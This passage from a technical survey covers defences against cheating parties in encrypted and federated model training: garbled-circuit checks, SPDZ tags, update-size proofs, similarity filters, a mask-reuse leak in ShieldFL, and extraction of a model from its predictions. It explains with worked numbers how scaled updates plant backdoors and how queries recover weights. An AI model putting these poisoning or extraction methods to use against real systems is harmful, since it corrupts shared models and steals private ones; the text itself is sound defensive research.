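Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues estimate that fully homomorphic encryption takes at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the other two techniques. They suggest placing servers with different owners close together, for example in the same data centre, so that the servers can exchange data quickly without one company controlling both.

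Training on shares is faster if the hospitals can find servers they trust not to collude. If they cannot, they can use POSEIDON. These speeds are all for settings where everyone follows the protocol. A garbler who cheats could send a circuit that computes something other than the agreed function.

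## Detecting cheating in joint computation

Garbling hides a circuit's values from the evaluator, which also prevents the evaluator from seeing whether the garbler built the agreed circuit. Secret sharing has a similar weakness, because each share looks random whether or not its holder has changed it. Protocols that withstand malicious parties therefore add checks that expose a cheater without revealing the hidden values.

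### A garbler who cheats

Suppose hospitals A and B again want to know whether both have treated a patient with a rare disease, but B may need permission to discuss its case. The agreed output is 1 only if both have treated such a patient and B has permission. Only A learns the output, and if B lacks permission, A should learn nothing about B's patients.

Both hospitals have had a patient, so B gets 320, the label for 1, from the first gate. In the second gate, the permission bit's labels are 704 for 0 and 459 for 1, and the output labels are 118 for 0 and 947 for 1. B has no permission, so it holds 704. If the scrambling function H maps 320 and 704 to 551, the matching row should contain 551 + 118 = 669, but a dishonest A could enter 551 + 947 modulo 1,000, which is 498. B then subtracts 551, gets 947 and returns it, and A learns that B has treated a patient. B doesn't notice because 669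 and 498 look equally random and it doesn't know what the output labels mean.

A training circuit has billions of gates in which to hide such a change. Hashemi, Forte and Ganji (2025) point out in *GuardianMPC* that a company hired to train a network could also use a false circuit to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

A can also garble the correct circuit but cheat in the oblivious transfer. For the permission bit, it offers the real label for 0 and a useless number instead of the label for 1. If B has no permission, the computation works normally. If B has permission, it gets nonsense and complains, so A learns the bit from B's reaction.

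The usual fix is for B to split its bit into, say, 40 random bits that XOR to it. The circuit XORs them back together, which needs no garbled rows. If A spoils one label for one of these bits, B fails half the time, whatever its real bit is. A could learn something only by spoiling one label for each of the 40 bits, and then B would almost certainly fail whether its real bit is 0 or 1.

Cheating can also defeat designs that do not use garbling. In *PrivDNN* (2026), the model owner decrypts values for the data owners, so a cheating data owner can submit the encrypted weights and get back the whole model.

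### Garbling many copies and opening some

In cut-and-choose, A garbles the circuit many times with fresh labels, and B picks some of the copies for A to open. A opens a copy by sending the short random seed used to make it, and B checks the copy by regenerating it from the seed. If all the opened copies are correct, B evaluates the others and takes the majority output.

Suppose A makes 10 copies and B opens 5. To control the majority of the remaining 5, A has to spoil at least 3 copies without B opening any of them. B can choose 5 copies in 252 ways, and 21 of these miss all three spoiled copies, so A has a 1 in 12 chance of escaping detection. With 20 copies, half of them opened, the chance falls to 1 in 185, and with 128 it is below 1 in 2 trillion. Hashemi and colleagues note that designers typically aim for 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

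B must not stop if the evaluated copies disagree. Otherwise A could build one copy that fails only when B's bit is 1, and learn the bit from whether B stops. A could also enter different inputs in different copies, so it has to commit to its inputs beforehand and show that every copy uses them.

Checking for cheating makes garbled training even more impractical. In the network that SecureML trained, one training step on one handwritten digit takes about 11 GB of garbled gates. If A sends only the 64 copies that B evaluates, the step takes about 700 GB. The parties can reduce this total somewhat by checking one large pool of copies for many steps, since each step uses the same circuit.

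LEGO protocols check single gates instead of whole circuits. A garbles many gates, B opens a random sample, and the two join the remaining gates into a circuit, with several gates at each position in case the sample missed a few bad ones. According to Hashemi and colleagues, this saves a factor that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

Joining two gates requires converting the output labels of one into the input labels of the other. Suppose one wire has the labels 0110 for 0 and 1101 for 1, and the next wire has 1100 for 0 and 0111 for 1. A reveals the XOR of the two labels for 0, which is 1010. B XORs this with whichever label it holds, turning 0110 into 1100 or 1101 into 0111, without learning the bit. A has to commit to all its labels beforehand so that it cannot lie about the XOR.

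### Tags that expose altered shares

A party that adds 3 to its piece of a secret-shared number also adds 3 to the number itself. SPDZ, a family of protocols that began with a 2012 paper by Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias, detects this by giving every shared number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. The parties hold the number, the key and the tag in pieces.

The three hospitals can protect a weight of 16 in this way. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101.

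| | Piece of the weight | Piece of the key | Piece of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 8 | 31 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Hospital C | 27 | 56 | 45 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 16 | 23 | 65 |

The tag is correct because 23 × 16 = 368, which leaves a remainder of 65. To reveal the weight, the hospitals announce their pieces of it and add them up. Suppose C announces 30 instead of 27, so the total is 19 instead of 16. To check the total, each hospital multiplies it by its piece of the key and subtracts the product from its piece of the tag.

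| | Check with the true total, 16 | Check with the false total, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4 | 81 |
| Hospital B | 39 | 61 |
| Hospital C | 58 | 92 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 0 | 32 |

The sum should be 0, so A and B know that somebody has cheated, and they stop. C could have escaped detection by reporting 60 instead of 92. To do so, it would have had to change its number by 69, its error of 3 multiplied by the key, 23. C does not know the key, and each of the 101 possible keys requires a different change, so a guess has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding. Real systems use a 128-bit prime, which makes the chance negligible. The hospitals also commit to their check numbers before revealing any of them, because otherwise C could wait to see the other two, 81 and 61, and work out that it needs 60.

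The modulus has to be prime for this to work. Modulo 100, an error of 50 multiplied by any even key gives 0, so C would escape detection half the time. Ordinary processors calculate fastest modulo a power of two, which has the same problem. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning with SPDZ*, Sharma, Xing and Liu describe SPDZ2k, a variant that solves it by calculating with extra binary digits and protecting only the lower ones. In their benchmark, a million multiplications took 16 milliseconds modulo a power of two and 71 milliseconds modulo a prime of the same length.

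The hospitals can tag a new number without anyone knowing the key. Before training, they prepare random numbers that already have tags. If A wants to enter 16 and the next prepared number is 70, the others send A their pieces of 70, and A announces 16 − 70, which is 47 modulo 101. One hospital adds 47 to its piece of the number, and every hospital adds 47 times its piece of the key to its piece of the tag.

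To add two shared numbers, the hospitals add their pieces and their tags. They multiply with prepared triples, as SecureML does, but the triples also have tags. The hospitals make these tagged triples with homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, and use up some to check others. They can also check thousands of revealed numbers at once by multiplying each by a random factor and adding the results. They choose the factors only after revealing the numbers, so a cheater cannot make an error of 3 cancel one of −3.

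### Authenticated garbling

Authenticated garbling, which Wang, Ranellucci and Katz introduced in 2017, uses tags to make a single garbled circuit safe. In basic garbling, A knows which row belongs to which inputs because it alone decides which label on a wire is even. In authenticated garbling, A and B each contribute a secret bit to that decision, so neither knows the order of the rows. If A spoils a row, the chance that B needs that row does not depend on B's inputs, so B's complaint reveals nothing about them.

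A and B also each hold one piece of every row's output. B checks the tag on A's piece before using it, so A cannot change the result unnoticed. The parties need only one copy of the circuit, but they must prepare tagged bits for every AND gate. Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) preferred SPDZ for training in *Helen* because Boolean circuits represent matrix operations inefficiently.

### Privacy without correctness

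A protocol can keep data private from a malicious party but still let that party corrupt the result. *SecureNN* (Wagh, Gupta and Chandran, 2019) is one such protocol. Two servers hold the data and the model in pieces, and a third supplies multiplication triples and helps with comparisons. Every message a server receives looks random to it, even if it sends false messages, so it learns nothing about the data or the model.

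However, the pieces have no tags, so a server can change its pieces and ruin the model without the others noticing. Privacy also depends on a malicious server never seeing the output, since it could have altered the calculation to put private data there. Wagh and colleagues guarantee both privacy and correctness only if the corrupt server is semi-honest, and in either case only one server may be corrupt.

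| | Data stay private | Honest parties never accept a wrong result | Honest parties always get a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNN with one malicious server | Yes, if the server never sees the output | No | No |
| SPDZ with all but one party malicious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocols with guaranteed output and an honest majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SPDZ provides malicious security with abort, so any participant can prevent the others from getting a model.

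Guaranteed output generally requires an honest majority, because the honest parties must be able to finish without the cheaters. If two of the three hospitals may cheat, the remaining one must be able to finish alone. But then any hospital could finish alone from the start, and a cheater could read everyone's data. If at most one hospital cheats, any two can finish together, and the cheater cannot read anything alone.

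A trusted helper can relax this limit. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025), a third party that follows the rules identifies the cheating servers and gives their pieces to the honest ones. This works if at least two servers are honest. If only one is honest, it would hold all the pieces and could read the input, so the protocol stops. The system covers prediction but not training.

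### A peer who quits with the model

In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that fairness is impossible in general without an honest majority, so a cheater can sometimes get the result while the honest parties get nothing.

His argument concerns two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At every point, each needs a fallback answer in case the other quits. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree half the time. After the last message, both fallbacks are the agreed result, so they always match. If there are 100 messages, at least one must raise the chance of agreement by at least half a percentage point. Around that message, one party knows slightly more about the result than the other, and it can bias the coin by quitting when the result looks unfavorable. Using more messages reduces this bias but cannot eliminate it.

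No protocol can compute every function fairly, because fair coin tossing is impossible. Some functions, such as the AND of two bits, can be computed fairly, but there is no reason to expect that training a model is one of them.

In SPDZ, the opportunity to cheat comes when the hospitals reveal the trained model. Suppose A and B announce their pieces of a weight, 40 and 50, and C then disconnects. C adds its own piece, 27, modulo 101 and gets the weight, 16. A and B know only that their pieces add up to 90, which is consistent with every possible weight. If C does this for all the weights, it learns the whole model, and the others get nothing from the training.

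Zheng and colleagues accept this risk in Helen because the other parties can easily detect such behaviour and take legal action. That may be enough for companies with a contract, but probably not for anonymous phone owners. Hospitals that want to hide the model from each other can avoid most of the problem by keeping the weights in pieces and revealing only predictions. A peer who quits then gains at most the predictions it was about to see.

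### Helen

Zheng and colleagues built Helen for a few organisations with many records each, such as banks that want to detect money laundering together. Two large North American banks had told the team they were not comfortable relying on their competitors to behave. Helen trains linear models and keeps a participant's data private even if all the other participants are malicious.

1. Each participant condenses its records into a summary. With 90 features, the summary is a table of 90 × 90 numbers and a list of 90, however many records there are.
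2. It encrypts the summary with a version of Paillier that needs all participants to decrypt, and sends it to the others. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the summary has the right form and reveals nothing else. From then on, it cannot switch to different data.
3. In each of ten rounds, the participants compute updates on the encrypted global weights and prove that they used the summaries they sent.
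4. They convert the encrypted updates into SPDZ shares and combine them.
5. At the end, they check the conversions and tags, then decrypt the model together.

Helen hides the intermediate models from all parties and reveals the finished model to them in the last step.

Zheng and colleagues tested Helen by using it to train a model to predict when songs came out, with four participants on opposite sides of the United States. Each had 100,000 records with 90 features. Training took less than three hours, compared with an estimated three months for ordinary gradient descent in SPDZ. The predictions were off by 6.8 years on average, the same as those of a model trained on all the data without encryption.

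The three-month figure is mostly extrapolated, because the circuits were too large to compile. But even compared with the baseline's preparation alone, Helen was up to 98 times faster on the song data. Helen is faster largely because it uses the summaries, which keep the cryptographic work from growing with the number of records. Neural networks have no equally compact summary, so the method does not apply to them.

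### Neural networks with SPDZ

Sharma and colleagues used SPDZ to train two small digit classifiers between two computers on a 10-gigabit connection. For a network with one hidden layer, one training step on 128 images took 24 seconds, plus 354 seconds to prepare the triples and random bits. For a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the step took 29 seconds and the preparation took 479 seconds.

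The simpler network needs an estimated 2,000 steps to exceed 97% accuracy, and the convolutional one an estimated 7,000 steps to reach its target. At the measured speeds, training would take about 9 days and 41 days, respectively. Preparation accounts for about 94% of the time. The parties can do it before the data arrive, but they still have to do it for every step.

In *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack*, Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues (2020) measured how much time the stronger protection adds. They timed one pass through 60,000 pictures of digits on their SPDZ-based system, which withstands two malicious parties out of three, and on their own reproduction of SecureNN.

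| | SecureNN | SPDZ-based system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, local connection | 0.13 hours | 0.29 hours | 2.2 |
| Simple network, long-distance connection | 1.48 hours | 3.99 hours | 2.7 |
| Convolutional network, local connection | 0.78 hours | 1.65 hours | 2.1 |
| Convolutional network, long-distance connection | 3.54 hours | 8.51 hours | 2.4 |
| Simple network, data sent | 6.08 MB | 461 MB | 76 |
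| Convolutional network, data sent | 57 MB | 2.42 GB | 43 |

Accuracy was almost the same in both systems. Liu and colleagues call the extra time acceptable, but their figures leave out the preparation phase. SecureNN needs no such phase because its third server makes the triples during training. If preparation took 15 times as long as training, as it did for Sharma and colleagues, the SPDZ-based system would be more than 30 times slower than SecureNN.

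Most of the extra data comes from comparisons. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, computing one ReLU and its derivative takes about 42 kB, compared with 0.6 kB in SecureNN. Based on the same formulas, the data figures in the table seem to cover a single step on 64 images, so a full pass through the training data would take more than 900 times as much.

In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, Keller and Sun (2022) trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on digits in 3.5 hours using entirely hidden data. They also ran experiments with up to ten parties under both semi-honest and malicious security. The 3.5-hour figure is probably for semi-honest security, which is much faster than malicious security.

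### Neural networks with garbled circuits

GuardianMPC, a system by Hashemi and colleagues, uses a LEGO protocol to protect training from a malicious garbler. They trained SecureML's digit classifier, which has two hidden layers, and compared their times with SecureML's published figures. The online phase took 875 seconds, compared with 4,240 for SecureML, but preparation took 1.26 times as long, which would be about four days. They report the same accuracy as training without encryption, because garbling computes ReLU exactly.

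These times seem too short for a circuit of this size. Even with Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues' fast program, garbling every multiplication in fifteen passes through the pictures would take about a month on one core. GuardianMPC's evaluator, a desktop computer, would have to be about 3,000 times faster to finish in 875 seconds. The reported times probably do not cover all fifteen passes with every operation garbled. Hashemi and colleagues attribute the speed to sending data in batches over a local network, but this does not reduce the number of gates.

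### Protection for predictions only

Many systems with malicious security protect only predictions from a finished model. GuardianMPC's hardware acceleration made evaluation up to 13 times faster, but it applies only to predictions. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) covers predictions from image networks. Hashemi and colleagues describe Muse and its successors, SIMC and SIMC 2.0, which protect a model from malicious customers who query it.

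*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) also deals with a model that has already been trained. It describes a way for two parties to check that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer, without revealing the network or the input. In a general-purpose library, switching from semi-honest to malicious security increased the online time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data sent from 1.26 to 10.88 TB.

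A semi-honest protocol designed for this one task took 4.3 seconds and sent 113 MB. It uses function secret sharing, in which the parties hold pieces of a function, such as a comparison, instead of pieces of a number. A version with malicious security could be much faster than the general-purpose library, but nobody has built one for this task. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) proposes using trusted hardware to speed up malicious security for this technique.

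## What encryption cannot check or hide: false updates and the finished model

A protocol as secure as the trusted outsider protects everything between input and output, but it can't prevent false inputs or keep the output from revealing private data. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) presents attacks that let a malicious server use the output to learn about one participant's training data. The attacks work equally well if a perfectly secure protocol replaces the real one.

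### One false update among a hundred

Suppose 100 participants train a model, and the server averages their changes to a weight that now stands at 1.00. Ninety-nine of them report a change of +0.02, while the last wants the weight to fall by 0.50. If it reports −0.50, the average change is still about +0.015. So it multiplies its change by 100 and reports −50:

(99 × 0.02 − 50) / 100 = −0.48

The weight falls to 0.52, almost exactly where the attacker wanted it.

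A server that could read the updates would detect −50 among the values of 0.02, but a ciphertext of −50 looks just like a ciphertext of 0.02, and a random mask hides the difference equally well. If the server can read the sum, it may detect the jump and discard the round, but it cannot identify which participant to exclude from the next one.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors by scaling up one participant's update. One participant out of 30 taught a digit classifier to read 7 as 1 by scaling its update 30-fold in a single round. In a group of 40, one participant scaled its update 100-fold to make an image classifier label green cars as birds.

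### Proving that an update is small

The obvious defence is to limit the size of each update. If no participant can change the weight by more than 0.1, one attacker among 100 can move the average by only 0.001 per round. Designers usually limit the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, a limit of 4 for the digit model and 5 for the image model stopped all the single-round attacks, including three designed to work around such limits.

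The server cannot measure a hidden update, so each participant has to prove that its update is small. RoFL adds such proofs to aggregation with cancelling masks. Each participant commits to every number in its update, then proves that each one is within the permitted range.

Suppose the range is 0 to 15 and the hidden number is 9, or 1001 in binary. The participant commits to each of the four binary digits separately. The server can combine these commitments, weighting the digits by 8, 4, 2 and 1, and check that the result matches the commitment to the hidden number. The participant also gives a zero-knowledge proof that each digit d satisfies d × (d − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Four binary digits cannot represent a number above 15, so nobody can complete the proof for a larger number. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a more compact system for the same purpose. By its formula, a single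 proof of about 1.5 kB covers 262,144 eight-bit numbers.

A limit on an update's length also needs these range proofs, because the arithmetic is modular. Modulo 101, the update (10, 1) has squares of 100 and 1, which add up to 0, so it would pass any limit on the total. The participant therefore has to prove both that each number is small and that the sum of the squares is small.

The proofs take a long time to make. For 262,000 weights, a participant with 16 virtual processors needed about two and a half minutes, and a participant with two processors needed about eight minutes. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant's proof. Uploads grew from about 1 MB to 51 MB with a limit on each weight, and to 75 MB with a limit on length.

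Checking a random sample of the weights saves most of this time. The server chooses the sample only after the participants have committed to their updates, so a cheater cannot know in advance which weights will be checked. If at least 0.5% of the weights in a false update exceed the limit, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them is less than 1 in 100 million. Sampling does not work for the limit on length, because one oversized number can make the sum of squares wrap round.

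The table shows the time for one round with 48 participants, including training. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the times for full checks.

| | Image model, 273,000 weights | Text model, 818,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 s | 881 s |
| Limit on length | 2,250 s | 5,623 s |
| Limit on each weight, all checked | 2,216 s | 5,386 s |
| Limit on each weight, random sample | 131 s | 1,114 s |

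Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point in these runs. The text model takes so long to train that the sampled proofs add only about a quarter to the total time.

Systems based on homomorphic encryption cannot use these proofs directly. Lycklama and colleagues also tried proving the size of 8,192 numbers inside a Ring-LWE ciphertext. The fastest method required a trusted setup and took 208 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for RoFL's commitments.

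ACORN, the later system by Bell and colleagues, also uses zero-knowledge proofs of each update's size with a single server. It mainly reduces communication, with uploads more than 30 times smaller than in earlier systems with such checks.

### Two servers that check shares

The proofs are slow because one server has to check numbers that it must not see. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues) avoids most of this work by splitting each update between two servers that do not collude.

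Participants split their numbers bit by bit. A 5, which is 101 in binary, might become 110 for one server and 011 for the other, since these XOR to 101. The servers accept only three-bit pieces, so no number can exceed 7 and no separate range check is needed. The servers then convert the pieces into ordinary shares, compute the sum of squares and compare it with the limit, learning only whether the update passed.

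The conversion and the squaring use up prepared random numbers, much like SecureML's multiplication triples. In ELSA, each participant makes these numbers for its own update, which is far faster than having the servers make them together. A participant could cheat by supplying bad ones, so the servers test them first.

A malicious server could also send the other server a false message and watch how the result changes. But the participant knows its own update and all the random numbers, so it can compute in advance every message the servers should exchange. It sends both servers a short fingerprint of those messages. If the actual messages do not match the fingerprint, the honest server stops processing that participant's update. This check adds 7% to 25% to the running time.

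Rathee and colleagues compared ELSA with RoFL's published times, using 48 participants and a limit on length.

| Weights | RoFL | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 s | 1.9 s |
| 273,000 | 2,229 s | 7.3 s |
| 818,000 | 4,742 s | 18.1 s |

The comparison uses RoFL's slowest version. With random sampling, RoFL's proofs add about 110 seconds to a round for the middle model and 233 for the largest, which is 13 to 15 times ELSA's time instead of about 300 times. But the sampled version enforces a different limit, and the two systems send about the same total amount of data.

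ELSA keeps updates private even if one server is malicious, but that server can still falsify the average and let oversized updates through. The malicious server could also reject all but one honest participant and read that participant's update from the sum, so the honest server reveals a sum only if it includes a minimum number of updates.

Researchers disagree about whether two independent servers are realistic. Rathee and colleagues point to Firefox's usage statistics and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications, which both use them. Lycklama and colleagues spoke with companies and report that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running the second server. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* raises the same doubt and proposes range checks with a single server. Three hospitals that know each other may well manage it, since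 one of them could run the second server.

### Why a small update can still be false

A size proof shows that an update is small, but not that the participant trained on real data or trained at all.

Lycklama and colleagues tested what an attacker can achieve within the limit. A backdoor meant to make the digit model misread ordinary sevens worked less than 10% of the time throughout training, even though the attacker took part in every round, because the honest participants had many sevens of their own and kept correcting the model. When the attacker chose sevens with a European-style crossbar, which few others had, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. A backdoor that made the image model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach the same level.

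The attack was similarly effective when the attacker labeled the crossed sevens as ones and then trained exactly as the protocol required, without tampering with its update. A proof that every training step was correct would not catch this, because the labels themselves are false. Attackers can also create rare inputs by adding a small pattern of pixels to common ones, which raised the digit backdoor's success rate by more than 85 percentage points.

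Backdoors are hard to prevent because a useful model has to learn from rare examples. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, the model should learn about that disease from that hospital's updates, but learning from a single source in this way looks much like a backdoor.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider size limits worthwhile, because a single-round attack needs only one compromised phone, while a sustained attack needs more than 1% of all phones, which could be hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system. This argument holds for phones but not for hospitals. When ten hospitals train together, all of them take part in every round, so a single dishonest hospital can mount a sustained attack while supplying a tenth of the updates.

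The limit also has to match the stage of training. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit gives an attacker more room later. If the limit is too tight, honest participants have to shrink their updates further and training slows down. In RoFL, participants can report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. The server does not need to verify these reports, because false ones cannot move the median far as long as most participants are honest.

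### Comparing hidden updates

Filters that also check an update's direction can catch some false updates of normal size. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. To compute it, one multiplies the updates entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both lengths.

FLAME, a 2022 system by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, compares every pair of updates, keeps the largest group of similar ones and drops the rest. It then shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median to the median length, and adds noise to the average to remove what is left of a backdoor. In the private version, two servers do this on secret shares and use garbled circuits for comparisons.

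This is slow because there are so many pairs. A hundred participants form 4,950 pairs, so with a million weights the servers must do about five billion multiplications per round. At the speed Mohassel and Zhang measured for separate multiplications, this would take about 19 hours, although multiplying whole updates at once is faster. The filter can also drop an honest hospital's update because its patients are unusual.

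Comparing each update with one trusted reference takes far less work. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on its own clean data. Each participant then proves in zero knowledge that its model is close to the reference in both distance and direction. Both checks are needed because a model can pass one and fail the other. If the reference is (3, 4), a model of (300, 400) has a cosine similarity of 1 but is 495 away. A model of (−0.3, −0.4) is only 5.5 away but points in the opposite direction, with a similarity of −1.

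Peers can also filter each other's updates without a server. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes a general way to turn existing filters into protocols that withstand malicious parties. With 1,000 peers and 100,000 weights, one such filter took about 46 seconds of processor time per round.

### Weighting updates on ciphertexts

Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues (2023), in *FheFL*, use CKKS to let a single server reduce the influence of suspicious updates without decrypting them. The server calculates the squared length of each encrypted update, dᵢ, and gives that update a share of the average that falls as its length grows:

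share of participant i = (1 − dᵢ / sum of all d) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of participants, and the shares add up to 1. The server decrypts only the sum of the squared lengths.

Suppose nine of ten participants send updates of length 1 and the tenth sends one of length s. The tenth update's influence, meaning its share times its length, is s / (s² + 9). An honest update with s = 1 has an influence of 0.1. If an attacker scales that update 100-fold, its influence drops to 0.01. The maximum is 0.17, at s = 3. The formula works as a soft limit on size, but it ignores direction, so a false update of length 1 counts as much as an honest one.

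In the tests, 20 of 100 participants swapped the labels of two classes, such as cats and dogs. The table compares ordinary averaging with FheFL's shares, both without encryption.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FheFL | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, FheFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.5% | 97.3% | 12.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 84.6% | 22.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.8% | 52.9% | 62.4% | 2.3% |

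These figures seem noisy, because the CIFAR-100 attack against FheFL succeeded more often with only 15 attackers, 5.3% of the time. Encryption reduced accuracy by another two to three percentage points at a ring degree of 16,384 and by more than six at 8,192.

The server took about 30 seconds to combine ten updates of 8,192 numbers each. Combining updates of a million weights would take about an hour at that rate, so Rahulamathavan and colleagues encrypt only the gradients of the first layers, which fit into one ciphertext. Encrypting these gradients stopped the search attack they tried, but partial encryption has the weaknesses already described, and the server can read most of the model.

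Rahulamathavan and colleagues also do not explain how the server decrypts the result when ciphertexts are multiplied, as they must be to calculate lengths and shares. Each participant has its own key but uses the same random part, u, in its ciphertexts. The masks in a sum of ciphertexts therefore add up to u times the sum of the keys, and the participants can reveal the sum of the keys to remove the masks without revealing any single key. Multiplication gives each participant's result a different random part, so the sum of the keys no longer removes the masks.

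### A poisoning check that exposes updates

A filter needs information about individual updates, and a badly designed one can reveal the updates themselves. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found such a leak in ShieldFL, where two servers each hold half of a Paillier key.

ShieldFL compares each update with the previous round's global gradient. The first server adds a random mask to both while they are still encrypted. The second server decrypts the masked numbers with the first server's help and computes their similarity. Using the same mask for both is a flaw, because the second server can cancel it by subtracting one masked number from the other. Suppose hospital A's number is 16, the previous global gradient is 10 and the mask is 71. The second server gets 87 and 81, which differ by 6. For hospital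 B, with a number of 12 and a mask of 45, it gets 57 and 55, which differ by 2.

The second server now knows how far every hospital's update is from the same starting point, and that A's and B's differ by 4, so it lacks only the starting point. All participants receive the global gradient, and if one of them tells the second server that this gradient was 10, the server can calculate every hospital's update.

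Wu and colleagues fix this with a version of CKKS whose key the two servers share. The first server multiplies the encrypted updates before masking anything, then adds a fresh mask to the product. The second server helps decrypt the masked product and never sees a masked update. The check takes two rounds of messages between the servers instead of four.

They argue that ShieldFL could not simply have used two different masks because the result would be wrong, but this appears to be mistaken. Suppose the numbers to be multiplied are 16 and 10, and their masks are 71 and 40. The second server would obtain 87 and 50 and return an encryption of their product, 4,350. The first server has both masks and encryptions of 16 and 10, so it can subtract 16 × 40, 10 × 71 and 71 × 40 without decrypting anything, which leaves an encryption of the correct product, 160. The CKKS version is still faster because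 it packs many numbers into each ciphertext.

The repaired system relies on a trusted key centre to create the keys, and its security proof covers only semi-honest servers. When participants decrypt the global gradient, the system adds only ordinary encryption noise to the server's decryption share, much less than the smudging noise that Checri and colleagues recommend.

Researchers had already found leaks in two similar systems, PEFL and LSFL. Wu and colleagues trace the problem to a common design, in which the servers compare many updates with one fixed baseline. Reusing a mask for the baseline links all the updates.

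### Filtering with one server

In *VFEFL*, Cai, Han and Meng (2025) try to filter updates without two separate servers or a trusted third party. They use functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one chosen function of the encrypted values. For example, a key for the hospitals' weighted average would turn encryptions of 16, 12 and 14 into 13.4, but could not decrypt the 16. With ordinary threshold decryption, by contrast, the key holders can unknowingly decrypt whatever ciphertext the server submits.

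Each participant chooses its own secret instead of getting keys from a central authority, and together they generate random values that cancel when added. Each then sends the server its encrypted model and its share of the special key, with zero-knowledge proofs that both are correct. Cai and colleagues note that FheFL has no such proofs, so a malicious participant can ruin the decryption by sending a wrong key.

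VFEFL does not need a second server, but it assumes that its server follows the protocol and that at least two participants are honest. The server also needs a clean dataset to judge the updates against. A phone company could probably assemble one, but hospitals that rent a server because they cannot share patient records would have to find suitable records they are allowed to give it.

### What colluders learn from the sum

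None of these checks changes what the output reveals. If 99 of 100 participants collude, they can still subtract their own updates from the total to recover the last one. If 98 collude, they get only the sum of the other two. Rahulamathavan and colleagues therefore require at least two participants who do not collude.

Two participants are enough to satisfy the proof but give little practical protection, because gradient inversion can still work on the sum of two small batches. Someone who knows roughly what one participant's data look like could also estimate that participant's update and subtract it from the sum.

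Filtering makes the problem worse because each rejected update leaves fewer in the sum. If 60 of 100 participants collude and the filter rejects updates from 30 of the others, only ten other updates remain to hide each other. A minimum like ELSA's should count only the updates that remain after filtering, and allow for the colluders among them.

### Copying a model that participants can read

A participant who receives the decrypted weights can save them to a file. No encryption used earlier in training can prevent this, and nobody else can detect it.

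This affects most of the systems in this section. In ELSA, both servers hold the global model unencrypted and send it to every participant in the round. RoFL and FheFL also give participants the model to train on. They protect the updates from the server but do not hide the model from the participants.

The systems that hide the model, such as POSEIDON, do not check for false updates. In principle, participants could prove that an encrypted update is within a size limit, but they would have to prove it for lattice ciphertexts, and such proofs were about 40 times slower in Lycklama and colleagues' test. Participants also could not see how large their own updates were, because they compute them from weights they cannot read.

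### Recovering a model from its answers

Keeping the weights encrypted forever does not fully protect them either, because a model is only useful if someone sees its predictions, and those can reveal the weights. Suppose the hospitals keep their model, y = 1.34x − 0.04, encrypted and sell predictions. A customer requests the predictions at x = 0 and x = 1 and gets −0.04 and 1.30. The first is the constant, and the difference between them is the slope, 1.34, so the customer now has the whole model.

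The same method works for a linear model with any number of weights, d. One query with all inputs at zero reveals the constant, and d queries, each with a single input set to 1 and the rest at zero, reveal the weights one by one. Any other d + 1 queries also work if no query's answer can be worked out from the others, since they then give d + 1 independent equations for d + 1 unknowns. Helen's song model has 90 features, so 91 queries would be enough.

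Logistic regression returns a probability, p, instead of the total z, but the customer can undo the sigmoid:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.88 gives a z of 1.99, and the customer can then solve for the weights as before.

Rounding the answers helps little unless the hospitals also limit the range of inputs. If they round to one decimal place, the customer can ask about x = 1,000, receive 1,340.0 and divide by 1,000 to get 1.3400. If the hospitals return only a yes or no, the customer can search for the point where the answer changes, halving the interval each time, so 20 queries locate it to within a millionth of the original range. Enough such points determine the weights up to a common scale, which is sufficient to reproduce every yes-or-no answer.

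The last layer of a neural network has such a simple formula, though the network as a whole does not, so Kanpak and colleagues' system returns only the highest-scoring label. A customer can still train an imitation model on those labels.

Companies that sell predictions can look for suspicious customers, such as one who sets every input except one to zero. If the queries are encrypted, the server cannot read the inputs and so cannot make this check. It can still limit the number of queries each customer makes, but with a linear model, a limit low enough to prevent extraction would be too low for most honest customers.

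### Adding noise inside the computation

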